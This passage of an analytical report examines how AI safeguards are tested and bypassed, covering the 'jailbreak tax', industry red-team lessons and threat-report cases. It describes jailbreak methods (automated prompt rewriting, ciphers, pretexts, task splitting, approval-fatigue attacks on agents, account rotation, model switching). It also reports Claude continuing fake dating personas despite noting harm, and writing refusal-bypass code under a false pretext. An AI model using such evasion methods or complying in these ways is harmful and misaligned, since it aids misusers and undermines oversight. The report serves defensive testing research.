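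Jailbreaking is also open to far more people than malware evasion. Half of the contestants who answered a survey in 2021 had a background in information security, 38% in machine learning and 12% in software engineering. The organisers had added the phishing contest partly for people without much experience of Windows malware. Anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a jailbreak, though skill still helps. Zhu and colleagues took most of their 28 jailbreaks from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used some kind of code or cipher. Most of the 28 still did not get past the filters Anthropic was using at the time.

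### The loss of answer quality

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse a model's answers become when someone jailbreaks it. Judging whether a model has given good instructions for a weapon is difficult, so they used harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. If *a* is the accuracy of the original model and *b* is the accuracy of the jailbroken one, counting only the questions it agreed to answer, then

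jailbreak tax = (a − b) / a

The tax, or loss of accuracy, depended heavily on the attack. An automated method called PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt until the target complies, much as a person would by hand. On school mathematics, it reduced the accuracy of a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 by up to 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Another method, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, reduced accuracy very little but succeeded less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. Across all eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it damaged the answers. Ranking attacks by success rate alone can therefore give the wrong order for someone who needs correct answers.

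They also found that larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. But a year later, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested five Claude models on five sets of science questions and found that stronger models lost less. The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. This is partly because stronger models are better at reading ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not.

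The two results may differ because the attacks work differently. When a second model rewrites a prompt, it may drop part of the question or make it vaguer, and even a very capable target cannot recover what is missing. A cipher keeps the whole question, so a more capable target can recover more of it. Neither team tested this explanation. The teams also used different models and questions, and Zhu and colleagues studied only one company's models.

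Stronger models still lost accuracy on some tasks. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task by itself, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the best score. That score is a sensible estimate of what an expert who can recognise a right answer would get, but it is probably too high for a novice.

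An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy. It searches for text to put in front of a question so that the filter lets the question through. On the three models that Anthropic protected with filters, 92% to 100% of the harmful test questions got past, and accuracy on the harmless questions fell by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the added text misleads the filter while the model can ignore it. The Cylance bypass worked in much the same way, since the added game text changed the score and left the malware as it was. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case should not count on jailbroken answers being worse. Their evidence supports that for the strongest attackers, but the loss may still be large for a novice using a clumsy published jailbreak, and a tester would have to measure it for the particular model, jailbreak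 and task.

### How antivirus testers choose their samples

Antivirus testers have argued for decades about which attacks to use. Marx (2000), in *A Guideline to Anti-Malware-Software Testing*, already considered a single detection score unsatisfying. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) brings together testers and security companies. According to its *Sample Selection for Testing* (2018), the malware used in tests should ideally be real, widespread, recent and varied, and testers should collect it independently of the companies whose products they test. They should also describe how they collected it, so that readers can judge the likely bias.

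Writing new malware for tests has been more controversial. Virus Bulletin's *AMTSO members summit covers controversial issues* (2009) calls the debate long-running, and AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the "Creation" of Samples for Testing* (2009) sets out arguments on both sides. The Cylance case is a good argument for writing some. In a test that Cylance paid for, the testing company SE Labs had found that a 2015 version of the product could detect malware that appeared only in 2016 and 2018. The test was demanding and used real malware, but it did not include attempts to exploit the detector's bias towards approved programs.

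Testers of AI safeguards could follow the same advice by collecting jailbreaks that people actually use, keeping the collection up to date, and reporting separately on new attacks that experts develop for the test. Jailbreaks are harder for independent testers to collect than malware. Victims and security companies can share a malicious file, but private conversations with a hosted model stay with its provider. Outside testers mostly see published jailbreaks, which the provider may already have blocked.

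AMTSO also expects testers to confirm that their samples work. Its *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2009) lists minimum checks that a file is a valid program, and its *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2008) notes that some kinds of protection can only be tested by running the malware. The equivalent for a jailbreak is to send it through the complete hosted system, with every filter on, and check whether the answer is correct.

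## What Microsoft's red team found in 100 AI products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for ordinary security holes and try evasion attacks on older machine-learning models. By October 2024 it had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products. Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, published eight lessons from these operations in January 2025. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's term for its AI assistants. So in about three quarters of the products, a model was connected to other software that an attacker could also target.

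### How the team describes an attack

The team describes each attack under five headings. The *system* is the product under test, and the *actor* is the person the team imitates. The *techniques* are the actor's methods, which the team names where possible after entries in public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. The *weakness* is the flaw that lets the attack work, and the *impact* is the resulting harm. When planning an operation, the team starts from a possible impact and works back to the ways an attacker could cause it.

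Two of the paper's five case studies fit the scheme as follows:

| | Image jailbreak | Video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that reads images and text | An AI application that processes videos |
| Actor | Adversarial user | Adversarial user |
| Technique | Putting the harmful request in an image | Scanning the application's services, then uploading a malicious file |
| Weakness | Too little safety training | An outdated video component |
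| Impact | Content that could aid illegal activities | Access to internal resources |

In the image case, the model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in a picture. The flaw in the video application was a familiar kind of software bug, and the attack did not involve tricking a model.

The scheme leaves out much of what an attacker model needs. The actor in both attacks is an "adversarial user", although one attack requires only putting text on an image and the other requires knowledge of server security. The actors in the other three cases are a scammer, a distressed user and an average user. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give any actor's skill or budget, or report how many hours the team spent, so readers can't tell whether a novice could have found the image jailbreak.

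### Four reasons for doing without gradients

The paper's second lesson is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Bullwinkel and colleagues give four reasons, some better supported than others.

Microsoft's red team says that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. This claim is based on the team's experience. The paper has no success rates for either kind of attack and no count of how often the team tried gradient-based ones. Its examples are the image jailbreak, some well-known hand-written jailbreaks, and conversations that overcome a model's refusals over several turns. The only count of attackers' methods comes from Apruzzese and colleagues' 100 phishing pages.

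The model is also just one part of a larger system, so an attacker can combine weaknesses in several parts. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then hid instructions in material that the product would read, which made the product write a script using those functions. Running the script extracted private user data. The team wrote all the prompts by hand. This shows that such a chain can work, but the team's claim that the most effective attacks often combine tactics again relies on its experience.

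Gradient-based attacks also take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model. Both points follow from how gradients work, so they don't depend on data from the operations. But the access requirement is hardly an obstacle for Microsoft's own Phi-3 models, which the team also tested, because anyone can download their weights.

Finally, Bullwinkel and colleagues say that hand-made jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than *adversarial suffixes*, computed strings of text that an attacker adds to the end of a request. They give no count or source. This is the only one of the four reasons that directly concerns what people outside Microsoft do, so the missing data matter more here than for the other three. Even a good count of forum posts would be incomplete, because people tend to share jailbreaks that others can read and edit, and someone with a working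 computed attack may keep it private.

One successful hand-written attack proves that a particular system can be broken without gradients. The team also advises red teams to prioritise simple techniques and attacks on whole systems, because it argues that real adversaries are more likely to try them. Its own operations can't establish what real adversaries are likely to try.

### A saying about phishing applied to chatbots

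Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the AI version of an old security saying might be "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer", an observation they attribute to a study by Apruzzese and colleagues. To *prompt engineer* is to reword a model's input until the model produces the desired output.

The first half of the saying is the study's title, but the second half seems to be Microsoft's addition. Apruzzese and colleagues don't mention prompts or chatbots in their abstract, slides or poster. The nearest phrase, in the slides, is "real attackers guess". They posted the study on 29 December 2022, only a month after ChatGPT was released. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that the 100 phishing pages evaded the detector, when the detector had been uncertain about them. The study is therefore weaker evidence for a claim about chatbots than the citation suggests.

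Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about effort also applies to chatbots. In their eighth lesson, Bullwinkel and colleagues say that most models take little effort to jailbreak, and that this explains why attackers usually avoid methods that take a lot. They want defenders to make attacks take far more effort than the gains are worth.

Where defenders succeed, an automated search may become easier than writing prompts by hand. The second lesson held for most models at the start of 2025, but testers have to check whether it still holds for the system they are testing.

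### What a red team can show about criminals

A red team finds out which methods are enough to break a system, but criminals may use other methods. Red team members are professionals who know how AI products work, don't risk arrest, and follow rules that criminals ignore. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that Google's AI red team may attack only systems that its parent company owns and manages, and may not bribe or threaten anyone. A team that tries simple techniques first and succeeds also has little reason to try anything else, so its record will contain mostly simple techniques.

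Even the wording of a red team's instructions can affect what the team finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found large differences in the instructions, including whether they gave examples or defined harm. The researchers then rewrote instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks against each of five open-weight models, 22,500 in all.

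The vaguest and the most specific descriptions of the harm led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those with explicit definitions of harm led to fewer. The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because the five original sets of instructions differed in many other ways. The attackers were programs, and people might respond differently to the instructions. Still, Feffer and colleagues have a good case for asking red teams to publish their instructions. Without seeing Microsoft's instructions, readers can't tell how much they steered the team towards simple attacks.

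The objection weakens the second lesson as a description of criminals, but the lesson is still useful for testing. If a hand-written prompt breaks a safeguard, an attacker who knows the prompt doesn't need gradients, so the developer has to fix the weakness whatever other criminals are doing. The result is weaker evidence of the skill needed to find the prompt. The operation that extracted private data used no gradients, but a novice could not easily have planned it because it required understanding how the whole product worked.

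Comparing red teams' methods with a large record of real attacks would help settle the matter. But Fabian and Rosenblatt say such attacks on AI systems have so far been rare, and that this is why Google finds red teaming so useful. Google's team begins by defining an attacker's capabilities and goals, then uses threat intelligence and recent research to judge which attacks are practical. This is a reasonable way to choose tests, but it makes the results depend on the team's view of attackers.

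### Automation and human judgement

Microsoft's team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the replies. It includes PAIR, an attack that Nikolić and colleagues also tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that with PyRIT they moved from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation, so their second lesson shouldn't be read as a case for testing only by hand.

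They give two main reasons for automating. A program can try many more combinations of attack and harm than a person can. It can also repeat the same attempt, which lets the team estimate how often a failure occurs, since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In a test for gender bias, for example, the team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand. PyRIT's code is public, so criminals can use it too, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool can be used as a weapon.

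People still have to decide which harms to look for and which attacks are worth trying. For instance, there is little point in testing encoded requests on a small model that can't read them. People also have to judge many of the replies. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a model can recognise hate speech or sexual content well enough, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The team has asked subject experts to assess such replies in several operations. This seriously limits how far tests of safeguards against weapons misuse can be automated, because a program can produce thousands of apparent successes that only a few specialists can check.

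Other judgements depend on culture or on understanding how a person would feel. The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Refusals carried over surprisingly well from English to the other languages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not assume this would hold for languages with less training data. The team also posed as users in distress, and is working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies.

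Microsoft has since automated more of its red teaming. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* describes an AI Red Teaming Agent that speeds up the search for risks and a tool called RAMPART that turns a red team's findings into repeatable tests. Like OpenAI's regression tests, RAMPART's tests mainly check for weaknesses that a red team has already found.

### Other companies' red teams

Reports from other companies mostly agree that attackers can do a lot of damage through the software around a model. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025) describes the three most significant weaknesses NVIDIA found in its tests of dozens of AI applications: running model-written code without isolating it, giving users access to documents they should not see or change, and displaying links or images that can send private data to an attacker. Developers can fix all three in the application,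 without retraining the model.

NVIDIA's examples also show that an attack without gradients can take work. To run code on one system, its team had to write a prompt with several layers, some to get past filters and others to get around the application's own instructions. Calling this attack "simple" because it needs little computation would overlook the skill involved.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had an easier time attacking a bank's chatbot that had not yet gone into service. Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, report that the team took control of the database server through an exposed interface. It also altered the conversation history that the chatbot relied on, and the chatbot then let the team make unauthorised changes to accounts. This is only one case, and Mandiant describes the chatbot's security as low to moderate. A red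 team would probably have had more trouble with a finished product.

Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacking AI to social engineering, which means manipulating people into breaking security rules. They say many attacks don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics, which fits Microsoft's second lesson. But Google's red team also simulates more technical attacks, such as adversarial examples and attempts to corrupt a model's training data, even though it thinks the most important skill is to think like an attacker.

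Microsoft's team has since spent a year attacking *agents*, AI systems that use tools and take actions for a user. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the team most consistently bypassed the step where a person must approve an action. Sometimes it sent so many approval requests that people stopped reading them carefully, and sometimes it split a harmful task into steps that each looked harmless. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the system's design, which the team could often get just by asking the agent. An attacker who starts with black-box access may therefore soon learn much more about the system, though not the model's weights.

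These findings support using simple methods but also suggest that testing one prompt against one model would miss much of the danger. Microsoft calls the frequency of some failures "high" or "very high" without giving counts, so nobody can compare these frequencies with the earlier operations or with another company's results.

The attackers in these reports mostly want to steal data or take over a product. Fabian and Rosenblatt accordingly say that a model by itself is generally not an attractive target, apart from the theft of its weights. But it is an attractive target for someone who wants instructions for a weapon, because this person is after the model's answer. Such a user gains little from a bank's database or a badly protected document store. The advice to test the whole system still applies, since a gap between a model and its filters can let a harmful answer through, but many of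 the weaknesses these red teams found have little to do with this kind of misuse.

The balance between manual and automated attacks may also be changing. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security*, Fabian (2026) expects ransomware gangs and other criminals who attack on a large scale to adopt AI agents, because they care more about speed and volume than precision. He thinks highly targeted attackers will be slower to do so, since an unpredictable agent could expose an operation. Fabian advises red teams to build their own agents, starting with separate parts of their existing exercises. He admits there is little concrete intelligence on what attackers are building, so this is a forecast. It is about break-ins to computer networks, but criminals who learn to automate those could use similar tools to search for jailbreaks.

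## How malicious users were seen to get round AI safeguards

Companies that host AI models keep usage records, which sometimes show a malicious user's attempts in sequence. Several companies publish such cases in *threat reports*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including break-ins, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons work. The users it describes mostly got round safeguards by rewording a request, splitting it up, or switching to another account or model, though some were never refused.

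### Rewording and false pretexts

Someone linked to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but when the user prompted it again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. This is a simple case of manual iteration, though Anthropic doesn't say how many tries it took.

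Other users changed their requests when Claude objected. An operator linked to an Istanbul technology company was building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia. Claude identified one document as political defamation and refused some of the requests, so the operator negotiated milder wording and went on building. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted to score radio staff on their political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. The same operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used stories with anonymous sources instead. That refusal seems to have hindered the operator somewhat, which a count of successful and failed jailbreaks wouldn't show.

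Some malicious users make harmful requests look innocent by giving a false pretext. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes hackers who told Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on embedded devices so that it would help them find weaknesses in routers and file-transfer software. Google's investigators call this a simple technique. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, an earlier edition from November 2025 described hackers who posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where people practise breaking into computer systems.

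A program can also use a pretext. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and prompts it for the next place to tap. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the malware's built-in prompt gives Gemini a harmless role to get past the safety filters. In the first section's terms, this is a static attack that a program carries out without using gradients.

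These pretexts are hard to block because many honest people say the same things, such as security specialists who audit routers and students who enter hacking contests. Google's investigators don't report whether Gemini would have answered the same questions without a pretext, so it is hard to tell how much the pretexts helped.

### Dividing a task into harmless pieces

An Iranian user who wanted malware and phishing pages to use against people inside Iran first asked for some of them directly. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the projects into ordinary-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The user ended up with fake login pages and a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

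A safeguard test that sent this user's direct requests would have accurately found a refusal rate of about 90%, but the tester would have learned little about the method that worked. To measure that method, a tester would have to start with a complete harmful project, split it into pieces, and check whether the pieces still fit together at the end.

A group in northern Yemen used a similar approach to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. They already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude in place of software engineers.

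Splitting a task takes more planning than rewording a request, because the user has to know the task well enough to divide it and put the answers together. Someone with subject knowledge can do this easily, but the novice assumed in many attacker models often can't in fields such as biology or rocketry. Account monitoring is the natural defence, but the Iranian user worked through free accounts in 16 separate one-person organisations.

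### New accounts, stolen keys and resellers

Many of the evasions that developers describe were attempts to get onto a service, or back onto it after a ban, and did not depend on how a prompt was worded. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed one group trying a public script that automatically registers premium AI accounts, completes the text-message check, and then cancels the accounts. Another group used tools that pool accounts from several AI companies, so that no single account carries all the traffic.

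Some attackers use other people's accounts. An *API key* is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

Some malicious users buy access to AI services from resellers, so they don't have to steal credentials or jailbreak the services themselves. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft described one such reseller, a group it calls Storm-2139. The group collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, used them to enter AI services, and altered what the services would do. It then sold access with instructions for making harmful content, including fake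 sexual images of celebrities.

A ban may end the attempt for a user with a single subscription, but it may do little against one with a steady supply of accounts, such as a reseller, who can treat bans as a running cost. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Attacker models should therefore specify how many accounts an attacker can use, as well as how many hours and queries.

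Access controls sometimes work. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole API keys from an AI vendor by planting instructions in the vendor's automated test system. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group tried more than a dozen routes to that model, and all failed.

### Switching to another model

The virology platform's developer also built a way round refusals. In May, Anthropic's biology classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The developer added a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model, and later sent biology prompts to more permissive models from the start. Before releasing a new version, the developer ran a test to check that prompts Claude normally rejects did not reach it. Claude wrote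 much of this code because the developer had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

In a second case, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals. According to Anthropic, its classifiers kept this work off the stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. The company estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. That estimate is plausible given how weak the models were, but Anthropic is judging the effect of its own product and hasn't published the conversations.

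Neither the virologists nor the bird-flu researcher broke the filters. The virologists could turn to another company and the researcher to an older Claude model, so the protection each filter gave depended on how good the alternative was, which a test of one model's safeguards can't measure.

Malicious users may have reasons other than evasion for using several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models. An advertising agency might divide the work in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that malicious users may turn to different models at different stages of their work. Neither report's observation shows that a refusal drove the switch. The virology platform is better evidence because its developer tested for that.

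### Misuse that needed no jailbreak

A consultant in Mali used one Claude subscription to build a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic mentions no refusals and no attempt to disguise the work. The intelligence service runs the platform on its own computers with its own models, so banning the consultant stopped further development but left the platform in use.

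A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, and it wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the customer was paying to talk to a supposed human. In a few sampled cases, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

Two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins also met little resistance, in this case by design. Anthropic's biology classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and it allows much other toxin research because the same work may lead to painkillers. One of the two researchers told Claude to describe certain toxins vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in such work, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological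 capabilities only to vetted users.

Much misuse is even more mundane. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that malicious users most often use chatbots as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. OpenAI's October report describes criminals who added AI to their existing methods, including a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that wanted fewer errors. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly romance scams, other frauds and covert influence campaigns. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes one campaign in which six X accounts posted comments from a batch that one ChatGPT account had produced. Such comments look harmless individually, so the user doesn't need a jailbreak to produce them.

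The table below sets out the clearest cases. The skill column is partly inference, since the companies seldom describe a user's training.

| Actor and source | Apparent skill | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police academy user, China (Anthropic) | Knows police work | Prompted again after a refusal | Guidance naming ten citizens |
| Election platform, Malaysia (Anthropic) | Commercial software developers | Negotiated milder wording | Kept building the platform |
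| Malware developer, Iran (Anthropic) | Some programming and hacking skill | Harmless-looking pieces, many free accounts | Working malware and phishing pages |
| Missile group, Yemen (Anthropic) | Weapons engineers | Hid the purpose, split the work | Many requests blocked; rocket test apparently failed |
| Virology platform (Anthropic) | Capable developer | Resellers, new accounts, other models | Back within days of a ban |
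| Hacktivist, Europe (Anthropic) | Capable programmer | Stolen API keys | Entered at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Consultant, Mali (Anthropic) | Software professional | No jailbreak described | Platform in use |
| Hackers studying routers (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | Professional hackers | False expert role | Used for research; success not stated |
| Scam and influence operators (OpenAI) | Mostly ordinary users | Everyday requests, sometimes several models | Accounts banned |

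It has also become harder to judge attackers' skill from the results of their attacks. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse and found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how well they organised AI to carry out an operation, and no longer in technical skill. A lone hacktivist with a team of AI agents can now leave traces that used to indicate a professional group.

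### The search for a computed attack

Neither Anthropic's September report nor Google's May report describes anyone using gradients to jailbreak a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that, in early 2026, attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models". This presumably refers to something more powerful than talking a model into an answer, since the same report describes hackers using false personas. In February, Google (2026) had also said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups, although private companies often tried to copy its models.

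The closest thing to a systematic search came from one of those copying campaigns. *Distillation* means training a model on another model's answers, and Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of covertly doing this to Claude. The labs especially wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic tries to hide. One lab sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Claude rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

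The lab used black-box trial and error on a scale that suggests the attempts were automated. The safeguard it attacked protected a trade secret rather than the public, but the same method would suit attacks on other safeguards. The lab could accept a very low success rate because one working technique was worth thousands of failed attempts. A bounty hunter who rewrites prompts by hand would not imitate this attacker well.

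The case also bears on the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. An AI lab has machine-learning specialists, plenty of computing power, and white-box access to its own models, so it could compute attacks on those models and try them on Claude. If even such a lab chose to vary its prompts instead, that would be better evidence for the claim than anything a phisher does. But Anthropic published only a small sample of the labs' techniques, and some of the 12,000 may have been computed.

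Computed strings of text often look like nonsense, so investigators who read prompts can spot them more easily than researchers could spot adversarial examples in screenshots of phishing pages. But some automated methods produce readable text, which investigators could easily mistake for a person's writing. The lack of reported cases is therefore moderately good evidence that malicious users didn't use crude computed strings, but weak evidence that they didn't use automated rewriting.

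Attackers were automating other tasks. A group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents rebuilt the malware and tried again until nothing flagged it. This is an automated, adaptive attack on a detector, of the kind Biggio described in the Twitter exchange of 2022. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it needed a gradient. People who can build such a loop for malware could also build one that rewrites prompts until they get past an AI's safeguards.

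### Jailbreak prompts shared online

Public collections of jailbreaks are a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on a developer catching anyone. In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on sites such as Reddit and Discord between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 131 groups of similar prompts. Most contributors weren't active for long, but 28 accounts kept improving their prompts over more than 100 days.

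The researchers then tried the prompts on six models with questions from 13 forbidden areas, for a total of 107,250 samples. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. A developer could have found that prompt with a web search but had not blocked it. However, nobody had tested whether it worked throughout that time. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the answers were useful.

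In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched records of real chatbot conversations for jailbreaks by users who had not been told to attempt them. They sorted the tactics into about 5,700 groups, then had a program combine tactics into new attacks, which were up to 4.6 times as diverse and successful as those from earlier methods. The program made tactics invented by people more effective, so evidence that attackers write prompts by hand is a poor reason to test only with handwritten prompts.

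Both collections mostly record hobbyists. Someone who posts a jailbreak on Reddit wants others to see it, and may care more about beating the model than about using the answer. The conversations in the second study came from free services whose users had agreed to let researchers publish their chats, which a serious criminal would have good reason to avoid. The collections are a good source for imitating a novice who pastes in something found online, but they aren't evidence of what a weapons programme or an espionage group would do.

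They also describe an earlier generation of safeguards. The models of 2023 relied mainly on trained refusals, while the most heavily protected models now also have filters. Such filters stopped most of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks. Developers can also add a published prompt to their regression tests as soon as it appears, so a prompt that stays online for 240 days today may have stopped working in the first week.

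What people share has changed too. Google's investigators list public tools for registering accounts, pooling keys and disguising a browser. They also found hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude's coding tool that holds more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports and steers the model to analyse code like an expert. According to Google, criminals also sell services such as Xanthorox, which is advertised as an independent model but relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers don't see the jailbreak they are using, and sellers have good reason to keep working prompts secret, so the jailbreaks that matter most to criminals may be missing from public collections.

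In their threat reports, Anthropic's and Google's investigators describe no case of criminals copying prompts from forums. The closest example is a manual that a Chinese state security bureau wrote for its own staff, which includes a prompt telling Claude to play an intelligence analyst. Most of the users' prompts are unpublished, though, so some of the role-play ones may well have come from Reddit.

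### The users nobody catches

Every case in a threat report involves someone the developer noticed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, its enforcement team, partners and public information. Skilled users are probably better at avoiding all of these. As an invented example, suppose 900 people misuse a model with simple methods and 100 with advanced ones, and the developer catches half of the first group and 5% of the second. It would find 450 simple cases and five advanced ones, so advanced users would make up about 1% of the cases despite being 10% of the misusers. No developer knows the real detection rates, because that would require counting the people it missed.

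Some of the users in Anthropic's report were careless. Three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and hid their locations, then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. Anthropic observes that openly malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated user, while more capable users make each request look legitimate. Refusals also give the developer a chance to notice misuse, so a user who fails five times before succeeding is easier to detect than one whose first attempt works. This biases the report toward less skilled users, and the phishing study had the same bias.

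Outside tips give a rough idea of what a developer's own detection misses. Of the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes, it found two through tips, one from people investigating the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. Tips mostly concern activity that becomes public, such as propaganda, so outsiders are unlikely to report a person who privately asks for a laboratory procedure.

Malicious users can also hide their activity by using services with *zero data retention*, where the provider does not store the content of conversations. Part of the virology platform's traffic went through such a service. Businesses have good privacy reasons for wanting this, but it means developers can't inspect the conversations afterwards.

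Anthropic says its published examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. This favours spies, missile engineers and large criminal networks over people who paste in an old jailbreak and give up, so the reported users look more skilled than misusers in general. Detection has the opposite effect, making them look less skilled, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Counting the methods in a threat report therefore can't show how common each method is. The 832 banned accounts are a broader sample than a set of case studies, but they too include only people whom Anthropic caught.

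Anthropic started one sweep from a group of users rather than from its most striking cases. It examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. More sweeps like this, reported with the total number of accounts examined, would help outsiders judge how unusual the published cases are.

### Why Fable and Mythos barely appear

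Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, have stronger safeguards than its others. Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases in its September report, a distillation case, involved either model. In the section on hacking, it says more broadly that it found no malicious activity on them. But the cases were hand-picked, and Anthropic could only report activity it detected.

Anthropic suggests that the safeguards were responsible, and the distillation case supports this. Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. It is rare to know why a user left, and this is the strongest evidence for Anthropic's explanation. But Zhipu wanted large quantities of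 good training data, and someone who needs only one working answer could tolerate far more refusals.

Limited access may explain part of the absence. The general public can't use Mythos, so few criminals would have had the chance to misuse it. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, near the end of the period. But its late release alone is a weak explanation, because a reseller's customer had already used Opus 5, which is even newer, to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses.

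Many users may also have had no need for a stronger model. Fake news, romance scams and phishing pages don't require the best available AI, and even the hacking cases relied on familiar techniques such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. If Opus does the job with fewer refusals, criminals have good reason to use it. The safeguards would still have had an effect, but criminals who never tried to break them provide no evidence of how strong they are.

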